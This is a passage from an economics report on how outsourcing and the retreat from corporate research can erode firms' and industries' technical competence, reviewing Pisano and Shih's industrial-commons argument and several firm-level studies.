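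Inquiries have a similar bias, because investigators search a failed organisation for faults and usually find some. One Railtrack manager's inability to follow a discussion of track work became known because a train crashed in that manager's zone. Managers in the other zones may have known just as little. Hart-Smith gave his warning before the 787 existed, so it doesn't have this hindsight bias. But people remember the warnings that come true, and Business Week's equally confident 1986 forecast of American industrial decline mostly did not come true.

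Comparisons that include successes are more informative. Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues studied outsourcing at four aircraft makers. Embraer of Brazil pioneered it, Bombardier of Canada followed, and Airbus and Boeing adopted it later. The results ranged from great success to severe delays and lower quality, so heavy outsourcing does not always lead to problems like the 787's. Companies can also fail to coordinate their own factories. Airbus delivered its A380 about two years late after its German and French plants used different versions of the same design software, and wiring made in Hamburg did not fit the aircraft in Toulouse.

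Studying famous failures can also make outsourcing look safer than it is. A company that loses its competence may drop a product, or overpay a supplier for years, without anyone investigating why. Surveys of ordinary firms, such as Grimpe and Kaiser's in Germany, can detect some of these losses in the firms' results but give little detail about how they happened.

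## How outsourcing erodes the know-how an industry shares

In 1997 Willy Shih took over Kodak's consumer digital business, whose engineers were trying to build digital cameras on an automated line in Rochester, New York. In Harvard Magazine's *Q&A with Willy C. Shih* (2012), he recalls finding that nobody in the United States still had the expertise to supply the displays, image sensors, zoom lenses or shutter buttons. Kodak had stopped making all but its simplest cameras because it made its money from film, and American television makers had gradually given up most of their production to Asia. Each company had let go of skills that didn't matter to it at the time but later proved critical for new products.

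Shih later moved to Harvard Business School, where he and Gary Pisano introduced the term "industrial commons" for the shared know-how that American industry had lost. In *Restoring American Competitiveness*, Pisano and Shih (2009) argued that a firm that outsources weakens its suppliers and other firms in the industry as well as itself. On this view, a firm can lose access to skills because of other firms' decisions, whereas Fiat suffered mainly from its own.

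A commons can serve many industries. Thin-film deposition, which lays very thin layers of material on a surface, is used to make computer chips, disk drives, displays, optical equipment and solar panels. A commons also tends to stay in one place, because much of the knowledge is tacit and spreads mainly when people change jobs, and most people who change jobs stay in the same area. Anyone can download the data from the Human Genome Project, but Pisano and Shih note that the resulting drug research took place largely around Boston, San Diego and San Francisco. Delgado (2020) found that innovation and production were close together in many American industry clusters between 1998 and 2015, though this doesn't prove that either one needs the other.

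### How a commons erodes

Pisano and Shih describe a chain of events that begins when a leading firm outsources an activity and gains a cost advantage. Its rivals have to compete on price, so they often do the same. Jobs in the activity become scarce, experienced people move away or change occupations, and students avoid the field. Eventually there is too little work to support the suppliers, which close or move abroad too.

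Meanwhile the firms that outsourced production start to lose their process engineering, the skill of working out how to make a product reliably and cheaply. Process engineers learn from daily contact with a factory. Without these engineers, a company struggles to research the next generation of production methods, and without new methods it eventually can't develop new products. Pisano and Shih believed this applied to most high-tech industries, because in few of them can firms design a radically new product without considering how to make it. They also blamed cuts in long-term research, including the decline of corporate laboratories.

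The evidence for this chain is mostly examples. According to MIT Technology Review's *Innovation Depends on a Robust Manufacturing Sector* (2011), Shih once considered building a $400 million plant in Rochester to make image sensors, but the equipment was available only in Japan. Kodak could have imported it, but Shih feared waiting weeks for a technician whenever something went wrong, while a Japanese competitor could have one within minutes. He chose a joint venture in Japan instead.

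Shih also studied a multinational with thousands of engineers in India. Their average age was 27, while that of its American engineers was 47. The Indian engineers said the American operation had hired nobody for about six years. In *Does America Really Need Manufacturing?* (2012), Pisano and Shih report that many executives wanted to manufacture more in the United States but couldn't find toolmakers, maintenance technicians or production engineers. Many colleges had cut back their technical courses because too few students enrolled. Some executives may have meant that they couldn't find such people at the wages they offered, which would be a less serious problem.

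### Why each firm's choice can harm the others

A manager who correctly weighs the costs and benefits to the company can still damage a commons, because the company bears only part of the loss it causes. Suppose ten washing-machine companies share a region's motor specialists, toolmakers and college courses. Each company could save £3 million a year by moving its motor production abroad. Each move would also shrink the shared pool of expertise, costing the ten companies a combined £5 million a year through slower repairs and scarcer recruits.

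If that cost falls evenly, the company that moves bears £500,000 of it and comes out £2.5 million ahead. The other nine lose £500,000 each. Every company faces the same choice, so all ten move. Each then saves £3 million but bears £500,000 from each of the ten moves, or £5 million in total, and is £2 million a year worse off than if they had all stayed.

Let s be the saving from one move, L the total loss that the move causes, and n the number of firms sharing the loss equally. If s is between L/n and L, the firm that moves gains but the group as a whole loses. A single dominant employer would bear the whole loss and so have a reason to stay, whereas each of a hundred small firms would bear only a hundredth of it. The same reasoning could apply to other shared pools of specialists, such as AI safety researchers.

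There is no trap if the loss is small enough. If each move cost the ten companies only £2 million in total, they would all gain by moving. Pisano and Shih did not estimate the saving or the loss for any industry, so their argument shows that sensible choices can together produce a bad result, but not how often this happens. The calculation also leaves out customers, who may gain from cheaper washing machines.

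MIT Technology Review compares the problem to overfishing, except that firms also contribute to an industrial commons, by training people and giving suppliers work, and do harm when they stop. The loss may also hurt companies in another industry or companies that don't exist yet. American television makers had no reason to consider what Kodak would need for a digital camera twenty years later, so even if they had all agreed to protect their own commons, they would probably have kept too little of it.

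### From circuit boards to whole notebook computers

Pisano and Shih's fullest example is the notebook computer. In the late 1980s American computer companies began paying contractors in South Korea, Taiwan and China to put components on circuit boards. The contractors paid lower wages and could spread their costs over many customers. Outsourcing this work looked safe because the American companies still designed the boards, gave the contractors detailed specifications and owned the important patents.

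Profit margins on this work were very thin, so the contractors, especially those in Taiwan, looked for more valuable work. They persuaded their customers to let them assemble more of the computer, and then all of it. Since many of the parts came from Asia, they took over managing the supply chain too. Next they did the detailed engineering from the customer's general design. Notebook designers have to consult the factory often because so much has to fit into a small case, and the contractors eventually took over most of the design as well. By 2009 these "original design manufacturers" designed and made nearly all Windows notebooks.

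A contractor that can design and make a complete product can also sell it under its own name. Pisano and Shih thought most American notebook computer companies would end up like RCA and Sylvania, which had pioneered television manufacturing but were by then just brand names that Asian manufacturers bought and sold. Kota and Mahoney, in *Loss of the Industrial Commons Is an Existential Threat to U.S. Prosperity*, add that RCA and Zenith, another American company, moved television production to Asia because they considered the technology mature. Sony and other Japanese companies were still improving both the sets and the ways of making them.

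The forecast was too pessimistic for at least some computer companies. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Colocation of Production and Innovation* (2022), the economist Nick Bloom named Dell among the companies that innovated in the United States, produced abroad and made high profits.

Apple was already an exception in 2009. It outsourced the manufacture of its notebooks, iPods and iPhones and owned almost none of the plants, but it remained an informed buyer because its own people did the industrial design, wrote the software and stayed closely involved in choosing components. Shih has described Apple's product engineers spending much of their time in China, solving problems near the factories. This is expensive, but it gives them some of the contact with production that Pisano and Shih consider essential.

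Pisano and Shih wondered how long Apple could keep this up as design skills moved to Asia, and it has done so for at least seventeen years. Keeping production at home would not have guaranteed Apple's survival. In *Colocation of Production and Innovation*, Fort, Keller and colleagues (2020) contrast Apple with Gateway, which made computers only in the United States and shut down a few years after the country eased its restrictions on Chinese imports in 2000.

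Outsourcing can damage the American commons even while Apple succeeds. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, has argued that the specialised engineering skills needed for smartphones are abundant in China and scarce in the United States, as American Compass, a think tank that favours bringing industry home, reported in 2020. Apple can fly its engineers to China, but a small American company with an idea for a new device may not be able to afford that.

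### When production can move away from research

In their 2012 article, Pisano and Shih proposed a test for when a company can safely separate manufacturing from innovation, based on how modular the relationship between product and process is and how mature the process is. Modularity here means the separation between design and manufacture, not between a product's components. A novelist doesn't need to understand printing, but someone designing a drug made in living cells has to know a lot about growing those cells. Many industries fall in between, and their designers follow rules based on what the factory can make.

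A process is mature when it has little room left for improvement, which may not depend much on its age. After DuPont scientists discovered Kevlar, the fibre used in body armour, the company spent fifteen years and $500 million learning how to make and weave it commercially.

| | The process is mature | The process is still changing fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers can largely ignore the process** | Outsourcing makes sense, as for many kinds of chip | Contract manufacturers can do the work, but the firm gives up the chance to profit from better processes, as with the flexible circuits inside tablets |
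| **Design and process affect each other closely** | Production should stay near the designers, as in high-end fashion, where the cut of a seam changes how a garment hangs | Separation is most dangerous, as in biotechnology and advanced materials |

The test depends heavily on judgement, because designers and production staff often don't realise how much they affect each other's work. Pisano and Shih describe a biotechnology company that outsourced production to a distant supplier for financial reasons, with almost no input from its process scientists. The supplier was experienced but struggled to increase production. Shortages hurt the biotechnology company's share price, and another firm eventually bought the company.

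New technology can change which work a firm can safely outsource. Pisano and Shih argue that the 787's composites made Boeing's old rules for dividing up an aircraft unreliable. They also warn that mature processes can start to improve again, as happened in steel, textiles and contact lenses.

### The 2009 list and what happened next

In 2009 Pisano and Shih listed high-tech products that the United States could no longer manufacture, or might soon be unable to. Among those "already lost" were notebook computers, liquid crystal displays, rechargeable batteries, hard disk drives and conventional solar cells. Those "at risk" included memory chips, mobile phones, thin-film solar cells and carbon-fibre parts for aircraft. The table compares six items with later evidence.

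| Product | Verdict in 2009 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from firms without factories | Already lost | In 2026 TSMC of Taiwan controls most of the capacity for the most advanced chips, and its new Arizona plants lag behind those at home |
| Liquid crystal displays | Already lost | In 2020 South Korea, Taiwan and China shared the market |
| Flash memory | At risk | By 2020 the American share of production was down to 10 per cent |
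| Light-emitting diodes | At risk | In 2020 China and Taiwan made them |
| Mobile phones | At risk | In 2018 the United States imported about $70 billion of smartphones from China |
| Core network equipment | At risk | By 2020 the country depended almost completely on foreign suppliers for 5G equipment |

On this evidence, the list was broadly right about where production would go, but only the evidence on chips is recent. The other figures come from American Compass and from Kota and Mahoney, who were arguing for government action to restore American manufacturing. Those figures predate the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, so they don't cover any production that has returned since.

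Pisano and Shih also counted factories rather than companies or inventions, which makes the first entry on their list misleading. They listed chips from firms without factories as "already lost", yet three years later they used such firms as their example of safe outsourcing. The United States had lost the manufacturing of these chips, but American companies still designed them very profitably. Nvidia, which designs AI chips and relies on TSMC's factories to make them, is now one of the world's leading technology companies.

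Outsourced production also helped new companies enter the industry. Kuan and West (2021), in *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence*, trace this to MOSIS, a service that the American defence research agency DARPA began funding in 1981. It gave researchers, students and small companies access to advanced chip production without a factory of their own. Commercial contract factories followed later in the decade, and design firms then entered "in droves". The commons therefore gained many designers who could never have paid for a plant, even though it lost factories in one country.

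Batteries fit Pisano and Shih's argument better. The University of Texas licensed lithium-ion technology to Sony when hardly anyone in the United States made consumer electronics. Asian electronics companies improved the batteries for their own products and then for laptops. When carmakers needed large batteries for electric cars, the experienced manufacturers were in Japan, South Korea and China. General Motors planned to buy the Chevrolet Volt's most valuable component, its battery, from South Korea. The American companies that had left consumer electronics couldn't have known they were also giving up part of the car industry.

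Solar panels are a more doubtful case. Several Asian countries built their solar industries on skills from making chips and flat screens, and the Indian company Moser Baer drew on its experience of coating optical discs. But Pisano and Shih accepted that subsidies also gave Chinese manufacturers an unfair advantage. They still thought no amount of American or European aid could make up for the lack of a nearby electronics industry. They may be right, but in this case the effect of lost skills is hard to separate from that of the subsidies.

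### Specialisation and the case against the commons argument

Critics of the commons argument point out that a country can lose factories without losing its ability to invent. *The Changing Firm and Country Boundaries of US Manufacturers in Global Value Chains* (Fort, 2023) studies "factoryless goods producers", which design and market goods but pay others to make them. These firms employ relatively high shares of American knowledge workers. Together with firms that own factories abroad, they also account for a disproportionate share of research and patents, according to the Tuck School of Business' *It's Time to Rethink How We Measure Globalization*.

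Official statistics can make this specialisation look like decline. When Apple sells a tablet directly from a foreign supplier to a foreign customer, American GDP may leave out the work of its American designers. Counting iPad sales would have added $6 billion to the American computer industry's output in 2011, roughly offsetting that year's fall in domestic computer manufacturing. Pisano and Shih relied partly on the country's growing trade deficit in high-tech goods, which is weak evidence that the companies themselves had lost skill.

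The best American data give some support to both sides. Fort and colleagues found that manufacturers' share of American patents fell from 91 per cent in 1977 to 54 per cent in 2016. Firms that had permanently left manufacturing in the 1990s and 2000s kept patenting at their previous pace. But firms with both factories and research sites received about 12 per cent more patents when their closest factory and research site were within five miles of each other than when they were over sixty miles apart. Bloom asked whether this closeness causes the extra patents or whether well-managed firms tend both to patent more and to keep the two sites close. Fort replied that firms seem to close mainly the factories that are far from their laboratories, which would help to explain why many go on inventing.

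A policy change in Taiwan allowed a stricter test. In November 2001 the government lifted its ban on making 122 high-tech products in China, including laptops and mobile phones, but kept it for others. Branstetter, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation?*, followed 484 Taiwanese electronics firms, including the contractors from Pisano and Shih's notebook story. Patents related to the products that moved fell, but most of the fall was in patents on products, and patents on production processes showed no clear decline. If the firms had been losing their process engineering, process patents should have fallen most. Patents also rose in related product areas that the change had not affected.

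Branstetter and colleagues conclude that the firms could still innovate but had less reason to improve products they could make cheaply in China. This is good evidence against the idea that moving a factory automatically destroys research skills. It is weaker evidence about outsourcing, because the firms moved production to their own Chinese subsidiaries rather than to other companies.

Gu, Lileeva and Trefler (2026) studied 6,024 Canadian firms in *On the Negative Consequences of Low-Wage Offshoring for Innovation* and found that buying more components from low-wage countries reduced research spending by 15 per cent between 2002 and 2011. About half of the fall came from firms that cut their research and half from firms that never started any. Firms that were not multinationals accounted for the whole effect, though the estimates for multinationals are imprecise. Gu and colleagues say Pisano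 and Shih's concerns are as relevant as ever, but they propose a different cause. Cheap components make existing products more profitable, so a firm has less to gain from developing better ones.

Neither study can fully test the commons argument, because both compare firms or products more exposed to offshoring with those less exposed. If a region loses its toolmakers, firms that kept their factories suffer too, so the comparison misses much of the loss.

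### Attempts to rebuild lost skills

Pisano and Shih called outsourcing production "often a one-way street" and doubted that American companies could easily bring it back. The clearest test so far is the attempt to make advanced chips in the United States. In May 2020, TSMC agreed to build a plant in Arizona, where it planned to spend $12 billion and employ 1,600 people. It has since expanded the project to several factories. The United States is importing shared know-how from the company that has it, much as the British shipyard at Barrow borrowed submarine designers from Electric Boat. Pisano and Shih had recommended a similar approach for cars, arguing that the American factories of Toyota, Honda and BMW did more for the country's shared skills than failing American companies did.

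In Harvard Magazine's *Five Questions with Willy Shih*, Shih is cautious about the results in 2026. He says building and running a chip factory costs more in the United States than in Asia. Complete self-sufficiency would take two decades and be prohibitively expensive, partly because the country would have to develop many specialised skills it lacks. Shih also regrets recent cuts to the research the CHIPS Act was meant to support.

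Money for factories may not be enough, because new companies also need nearby help to grow. Kota and Mahoney cite a study of 150 hardware companies that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These companies could find enough skilled people and money in the United States to develop and demonstrate a product, but most went abroad, usually to China, for the capital, production skills and large first customers they needed to produce it in quantity. The Hoover Institution's *Revitalizing American Manufacturing* (2025), which presents the work of technology analyst Dan Wang, similarly recommends concentrated industrial hubs and warns against relying on tariffs or subsidies alone.

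Finding customers is another difficulty for the new chip factories. Electronics assembly has moved to Asia over the past 25 years, so many companies that buy chips are there. Shih has proposed incentives for companies to buy American-made chips while the new factories bring their costs down.

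## Why large companies withdrew from in-house science

Pisano and Shih blamed the loss of shared know-how partly on the decline of corporate laboratories. For much of the twentieth century, large American companies paid scientists to look for new knowledge as well as to design products, and their discoveries included nylon and the transistor. From the 1980s, many of these companies closed their laboratories, shrank them or turned them towards commercial projects, and looked to universities and start-ups for new ideas. Companies could already buy research from independent laboratories in the early twentieth century, but American industry did most of its research in-house.

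### What contract laboratories could sell

In 1916 John J. Carty of the Bell telephone company proposed that manufacturers too small to run a laboratory should take their problems to a commercial one. He expected their fees to pay for better facilities, until each manufacturer could use a laboratory as good as a large company's. In 1956 the economist George Stigler also predicted rapid growth for specialised laboratories that sold their services to any firm.

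The history of contract research up to then gave little support to either of them. Mowery (1983) studied American manufacturing from 1900 to 1940 in *The relationship between intrafirm and contractual forms of industrial research*, and restated his findings in *The Boundaries of the U.S. Firm in R&D* (1995). Independent laboratories' share of industrial research scientists fell from 15.2 per cent in 1921 to 6.9 per cent in 1946. These laboratories were still growing, but much more slowly than manufacturers' own laboratories, where the number of scientists and engineers rose from about 2,800 to 46,000.

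The independents mostly sold simple services, such as analysing materials, and tended to avoid open-ended research. Between 1930 and 1940, firms that already had laboratories made up 43.6 per cent of clients at the Battelle Institute, 51.8 per cent at the Mellon Institute and 22.8 per cent at Arthur D. Little, well above their share of all firms. For the few complex projects, the figure was 47 per cent at Battelle and almost 70 per cent at Arthur D. Little. Firms without laboratories, which Carty had wanted to help, had trouble obtaining even the simple services. Company size may explain some of this pattern, since a large company is more likely to have both a laboratory and money to spend on outside help.

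Mowery argues that a client has to be an informed buyer even to propose a feasible project. Much of the knowledge behind industrial innovations also comes from a company's own factories and customers, which a contractor doesn't see. And contracts for advanced research let either side exploit the other's dependence on it. A contractor that has built a special furnace for one client's project may have to lower its price if the client threatens to leave, and a client that has waited two years for a result nobody else can finish may have to pay more.

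In-house laboratories helped their companies buy inventions as well as make them. AT&T's researchers helped acquire the triode, an early electronic amplifier, from the independent inventor Lee De Forest. Before 1940, Du Pont obtained many of its major innovations from outside and then developed them itself. Buying an existing invention was less uncertain than commissioning research, but companies still needed scientists to recognise a promising one and make it work.

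On this evidence, a company with no scientists could buy routine tests but not much else. The market has changed since then, but even the drug company Ehub, which outsourced its core research, had scientists as executives.

### How far the large companies retreated

In *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi measured the retreat by counting scientific papers with at least one author who worked for a company. They linked 452,297 papers published between 1980 and 2006 to 4,068 listed American companies that did research and development and had at least one patent. Over this period the companies took less part in scientific research but patented more. Part of the decline came from new companies that published little or nothing, but companies with established research programmes also cut back markedly. The fall was clearest in high-quality papers.

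An earlier version of the study, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), found that the share of companies that published anything in a given year fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to about 10 per cent in 2007, while the share that patented rose from 20 to almost 30 per cent. To exclude the effect of new companies, the researchers also followed 1,014 firms over time. Within the same firm, the number of papers relative to accumulated research and development spending fell by two thirds of the sample average.

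They then compared companies' stock-market values with their accumulated papers and patents. They estimated that a company with twice as many papers as an otherwise similar one was worth about 5 per cent more in 1980 but only about 1 per cent more in 2007. For patents, the difference grew from about 5 per cent to about 13 per cent. Investors apparently still valued inventions but no longer paid much for the ability to do the science behind them.

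Managers who bought other companies also seem to have come to value research less. In a sample of 29,752 acquisitions, buyers in the earlier deals paid more for companies that had published more papers, but buyers in the later deals did not. Only 971 of the acquired companies had published anything, so this result rests on a small part of the sample. After deals made between 1997 and 2004, the acquired companies' scientists published less, by about a third of the average. A firm that buys a start-up for its research may therefore get the patents but soon lose much of the research.

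Companies published less basic research, but their applied papers showed no clear decline. Greater secrecy should have reduced applied papers most, because they are more likely to contain something a competitor could use. Science had not become less useful to inventors either, since patents cited scientific papers as often as before and the papers they cited were just as recent. Companies with more publications cited science that was a few months newer, which may mean that their scientists kept up better, or only that these companies were working on newer inventions.

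Companies withdrew further from in-house science in industries where imports from China grew quickly, and when they narrowed their range of products. A company with many products has a better chance of using an unexpected discovery. In Europe, privately owned companies reduced their publishing about as fast as listed ones, so pressure from stock-market investors can't be the whole explanation.

Some fields were exceptions. Investors continued to value papers in biotechnology. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues note in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023) that IBM, Microsoft and Google kept doing research in artificial intelligence and quantum computing. Companies' share of the papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning rose from 10 per cent in 2004 to 30 per cent in 2016.

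### Universities, start-ups and large firms

The large companies that withdrew from science now rely on universities to do most of the basic research and on start-ups to look for commercial uses for it. They then develop the results and produce them at scale. Between 1981 and 2016, American universities increased their output of papers by about 75 per cent and more than doubled their output of PhDs. Their patents increased twenty-five-fold from a small base, after the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 encouraged them to commercialise their discoveries.

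In *The changing structure of American innovation* (2020), Arora, Belenzon and colleagues examined this arrangement because American productivity growth had been disappointing even though science kept advancing. They doubted that university research could fully replace corporate research as a source of inventions. A university chemist can publish once a reaction works in a flask, but someone still has to test whether it works cheaply in a ten-tonne tank. Corporate laboratories used to do much of this intermediate work, and universities and small firms may be poorly equipped for it. A large company that depends on them could have plenty of science but few inventions ready to develop.

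*The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, argues that corporate research arose in the 1920s to compensate for American universities that lagged behind the world's best. If so, companies had less reason to continue once the universities caught up. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, though, because corporate laboratories kept expanding after the Second World War, when American universities were already very strong.

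### Papers, patents and people

A company that relies on universities can read their papers, license their inventions or hire their graduates. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* separately estimates the effect of each on listed American companies between 1980 and 2015.

An exciting new technology can lead universities and companies to do more research at the same time, so simply comparing the two would mislead. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for changes in university science that had political causes. Subcommittees of the US Congress set the research budgets of federal agencies, and those budgets shift with the subcommittees' political composition. If a new majority gives more money to an agency that funds polymer chemistry, a plastics company will have more relevant university science to draw on, while a laser company will see little change.

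The table shows the estimated effect on a company when the university science relevant to it increases by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures vary. The effects are large partly because this increase is large. The last column refers to the number of employees listed in a directory of notable scientists.

| One standard deviation more of | Company's patents | Company's papers | Notable scientists employed |
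|---|---|---|---|
| University papers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| University patents | 51% fewer | 33% fewer | 8% fewer |
| PhD dissertations | 53% more | 22% more | 9% more |

More university patents also reduced companies' profits, which suggests that start-ups were using the inventions to compete with established firms. More PhDs increased profits. Companies at the technological frontier gained more from PhDs than other companies and reacted less to university patents.

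Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024) explains the weak effect of papers by comparing them to a cookbook. The chef Thomas Keller published the recipes of his restaurant, the French Laundry, and it stayed in business because readers got the recipes but not the cooks' tacit knowledge.

The final version of the study, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, is more cautious about papers. On average, it finds little direct response from companies "contemporaneous" with the papers, so papers could still matter years later, or indirectly through the graduates who learn from them. Papers also did more for companies in the life sciences and for those near the frontier. *Management Science* had accepted the study by April 2026, according to Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2026).

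These results suggest that a washing-machine company would be unwise to replace its chemists with journal subscriptions if it wants to use new research on cold-water detergents. It could license a university's patent, but a start-up might sell a rival detergent based on the same research. Hiring a chemist who has just finished a PhD on the subject looks more promising, although the company would then be rebuilding some of the in-house science it had hoped to do without.

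### A lost capability or a sensible retreat

When companies retreated from in-house science, they may have given up a capability they needed, or they may have sensibly stopped paying for discoveries that helped their competitors. The usual example of such a discovery is the graphical user interface, the windows and icons on a computer screen. Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory invented it, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it. However, the laboratory's work on the laser printer, which was closer to Xerox's main business, repaid the company's investment.

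In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) examined 800,000 papers by 3,807 companies and counted how often each company's own patents and its rivals' patents cited its papers. Companies published more when their own inventions used their science and less when their rivals' inventions used it, and their stock-market values followed the same pattern. Between 1980 and 2015, citations by rivals increased faster than citations by the companies themselves.

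The estimates also suggest that a little over six uses by a company's own patents made up for the harm from ten uses by rivals, so leakage doesn't make research a bad investment for a company that uses enough of its own research. But only 734 of the 2,781 companies that published ever cited one of their own papers in a patent. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that leakage caused the cuts. In the published version, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) conclude that companies are likely to give research a smaller share of their budgets as they become more sensitive to rivals' use of it.

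This is good evidence that many companies had a reason to do less science, but it doesn't show that they still did enough. Low stock-market values for research show only what investors believed, and investors may have missed the delayed costs. Cohen and Levinthal's formula also implies that companies had more reason to do their own research as universities produced more, yet they did less. The companies may have made a mistake, or they may have needed fewer scientists to follow university research than the formula suggests.

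Counting a company's papers can't establish whether it has lost the competence to use outside research, because it could stop publishing and still employ people who read the literature, repeat important experiments and advise on what to buy. Another company with the same publication record might have dismissed those people too. Both might have been right that making discoveries was no longer profitable, but the second would also have lost the competence to use discoveries made elsewhere.

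To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know which scientists left and how good the companies' later purchases of outside research were. They could compare companies that cut research for a reason unrelated to their prospects, such as the end of a state tax credit, with similar companies that didn't. For the ten years after the cuts, they could record what each company paid for licences and start-ups, how many of these purchases it later wrote off, and how long it took to use new discoveries. If the retreat was sensible, the companies that cut research should have made purchases about as good as those of the other companies. If they lost a capability they needed, their purchases should have gradually become worse, especially in fast-moving fields.

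Knowing which projects the companies cut would also help explain why they withdrew. Managers worried about leakage would have cut the research that rivals used most and kept what their own company used, while managers who only wanted to reduce spending, or who were copying other firms, would probably have cut both.

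## What studies of many firms have measured

Studies of hundreds or thousands of firms avoid the bias of looking only at famous failures, because they include ordinary companies that outsourced without a crisis. Ideally, researchers would test how well each firm could specify and judge technical work, wait while some outsourced it, and then test them all again. In practice, they have mostly used data that surveys and patent offices already record, such as sales of new products, numbers of research staff and objections to rivals' patents. Many of these figures measure a firm's performance, which can fall while its competence stays the same.

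### A tipping point that hardly any firm reaches

Grimpe and Kaiser produced an influential estimate of how much outsourcing is too much. They combined three rounds of the German part of a European innovation survey, for a total of 4,564 observations of 3,966 manufacturing and service firms, all of which had introduced new products. They measured success by the share of a firm's sales that came from products new to the market. This share averaged 10.6 per cent in firms that outsourced research and 7.5 per cent in firms that didn't. About a third of the firms outsourced research, and they spent an average of 2 per cent of sales on it.

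Grimpe and Kaiser then fitted an equation that allowed success to rise with outsourcing and later fall. The part of it that involves outsourcing is:

success = 0.985x − 0.567x² + 0.145xr

Here x and r are a firm's spending on outside and in-house research, each divided by its sales. The middle term is negative and eventually outgrows the others, so the curve is shaped like an upside-down U. The last term makes outside research more valuable to a firm that also does its own. It therefore seems that some outsourcing helps, too much does harm, and in-house research gives some protection.

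The problem is that the curve turns down at a level of spending that few, if any, of the firms reached. A firm with no in-house research would have to spend 0.985 ÷ (2 × 0.567), or about 87 per cent of its sales, on outside research each year before further spending did harm. Among the firms that outsourced research, 90 per cent spent no more than 4 per cent of sales on it, and 99 per cent spent no more than 38 per cent. Only about 15 of the 1,511 observations of these firms are therefore above 38 per cent, and the peak is at more than twice that level.

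The downturn comes from the type of curve that Grimpe and Kaiser chose. Such a curve has to turn down somewhere if the gains from outsourcing shrink at all, even if no firm in the data lost by outsourcing more. In the fitted equation, a firm that already spends 4 per cent of its sales on outside research still gains 95 per cent as much from an extra pound as from the first. At 38 per cent of sales, it gains 56 per cent as much. A curve that gradually levelled off might describe these shrinking gains just as well and would never turn down. The peak also moves a long way when the equation changes. It comes at about 116 per cent of sales in the simplest version and, in one that allows for collaboration with other organisations, at 64 per cent for firms that don't collaborate.

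Grimpe and Kaiser acknowledge that firms rarely reach the peak, and suggest that managers sensibly stop before outsourcing does harm. They may be right, but the survey therefore contains almost no evidence about what happens to firms that outsource very heavily.

The protection from in-house research is statistically significant but small. According to the equation, a firm that spends 10 per cent of its sales on its own research gets only about 1.5 per cent more from its first pound of outside research than a firm that does no research of its own. Collaboration made a bigger difference, with each additional type of partner, such as customers or universities, increasing the initial benefit by about 15 per cent. This may be because working with partners teaches a firm how to deal with contractors, as Grimpe and Kaiser argue, or because competent firms attract more partners.

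### Why the German study couldn't follow firms over time

Comparing different firms can easily mislead, because a well-run firm may both choose good contractors and launch successful products. Economists often deal with this by using firm fixed effects, which compare each firm only with itself in other years. This removes the effect of anything about the firm that doesn't change, such as consistently good management.

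Grimpe and Kaiser could not do this because the method requires at least three consecutive observations of each firm, and their average firm appeared only 1.2 times. The firms that appeared more than once had also changed too little between surveys. They used random effects instead, which assumes that a firm's unmeasured qualities are unrelated to how much it outsources. They controlled for many differences between firms, including size, age, exports and the share of employees with a college education, but a survey can't easily measure good management.

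The study also did not measure competence. Grimpe and Kaiser offer three reasons why heavy outsourcing might do harm: competitors can hire the same contractors, which makes the knowledge less distinctive; the client becomes worse at integrating what it buys; and its managers have less time for other innovation work. Only the second is the hollowing out that concerns this report, but any of the three could reduce sales of new products.

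Grimpe and Kaiser base their account of the loss of integrative ability largely on Weigelt's 2009 study of banks that outsourced new technology. They cite it for the point that tacit knowledge tends to stay with the supplier and the finding that experience can partly make up for this. The study addresses the question more directly than a survey of sales does, but banks buy technology mainly to serve their customers, so the results may not apply to a manufacturer that has to develop the next version.

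### Two ways of using outside research

Un and Rodríguez (2018), in *Learning from R&D outsourcing vs. learning by R&D outsourcing*, tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether outsourcing helps innovation. They distinguished between using outside research directly and using it indirectly. For example, a washing-machine company uses research directly when it buys a finished design for a quieter pump and installs it. If its own engineers instead combine the pump research with their work on drums and springs, the use is indirect, and they and the outside researchers have to learn to understand each other.

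Un and Rodríguez expected a little direct use of outsourced research to help a firm innovate, but a lot to do harm by weakening the firm's own ability to innovate. They expected indirect use to do harm at low levels and help at high levels, because a firm that outsources only a little has no reason to sort out the difficulties of working together. They tested this on 761 manufacturing firms in Spain between 1990 and 2002, counting the new products each firm introduced in a year. The fitted curves had the expected shapes.

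These curves have the same weakness as the German one. The benefit of direct use peaks when a firm spends 178 euros on outside research for every thousand euros of sales, and the indirect effect stops getting worse at 158 euros. No firm in the sample spent more than 98, so neither curve had turned within the range of the data. As spending rose within that range, the benefit of direct use and the harm from indirect use both kept growing, but more slowly. Un and Rodríguez also acknowledge that they had no data on the mechanisms they proposed. They did not know which research the firms used directly, or whether anyone's ability to innovate had declined.

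Like Grimpe and Kaiser, they used random effects. They considered fixed effects unsuitable because these would have excluded firms that never introduced a new product. Their measure counts a product as new if it is new to the firm, so a minor product copied from a competitor counts as much as a major invention.

The Spanish and German results conflict on whether in-house research increases the benefit of outside research. In Germany it did so slightly, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts. In Spain it reduced the benefit, by about 7 per cent for a firm with average in-house spending and by more for firms that spent more. *Do specialists exit the firm outsourcing its R&D?* (Wang 2014) cites a 2012 study by John Hagedoorn and Ning Wang that may explain the difference. They found that outside research made in-house research more productive in firms that did a lot of in-house research and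 less productive in firms that did little. The German firms spent an average of 6.6 per cent of sales on their own research, while the Spanish firms spent about 0.5 per cent. Many of the Spanish firms may have had too few researchers to make good use of a contractor's work. But this explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also chose their firms differently and measured different outcomes.

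### Outsourcing patents and losing sight of rivals

In the most direct test of lost judgement, *The Hidden Costs of Outsourcing*, Reitzig and Wagner (2010) examined whether firms that pay outside lawyers to file their patents become worse at noticing competitors' patents.

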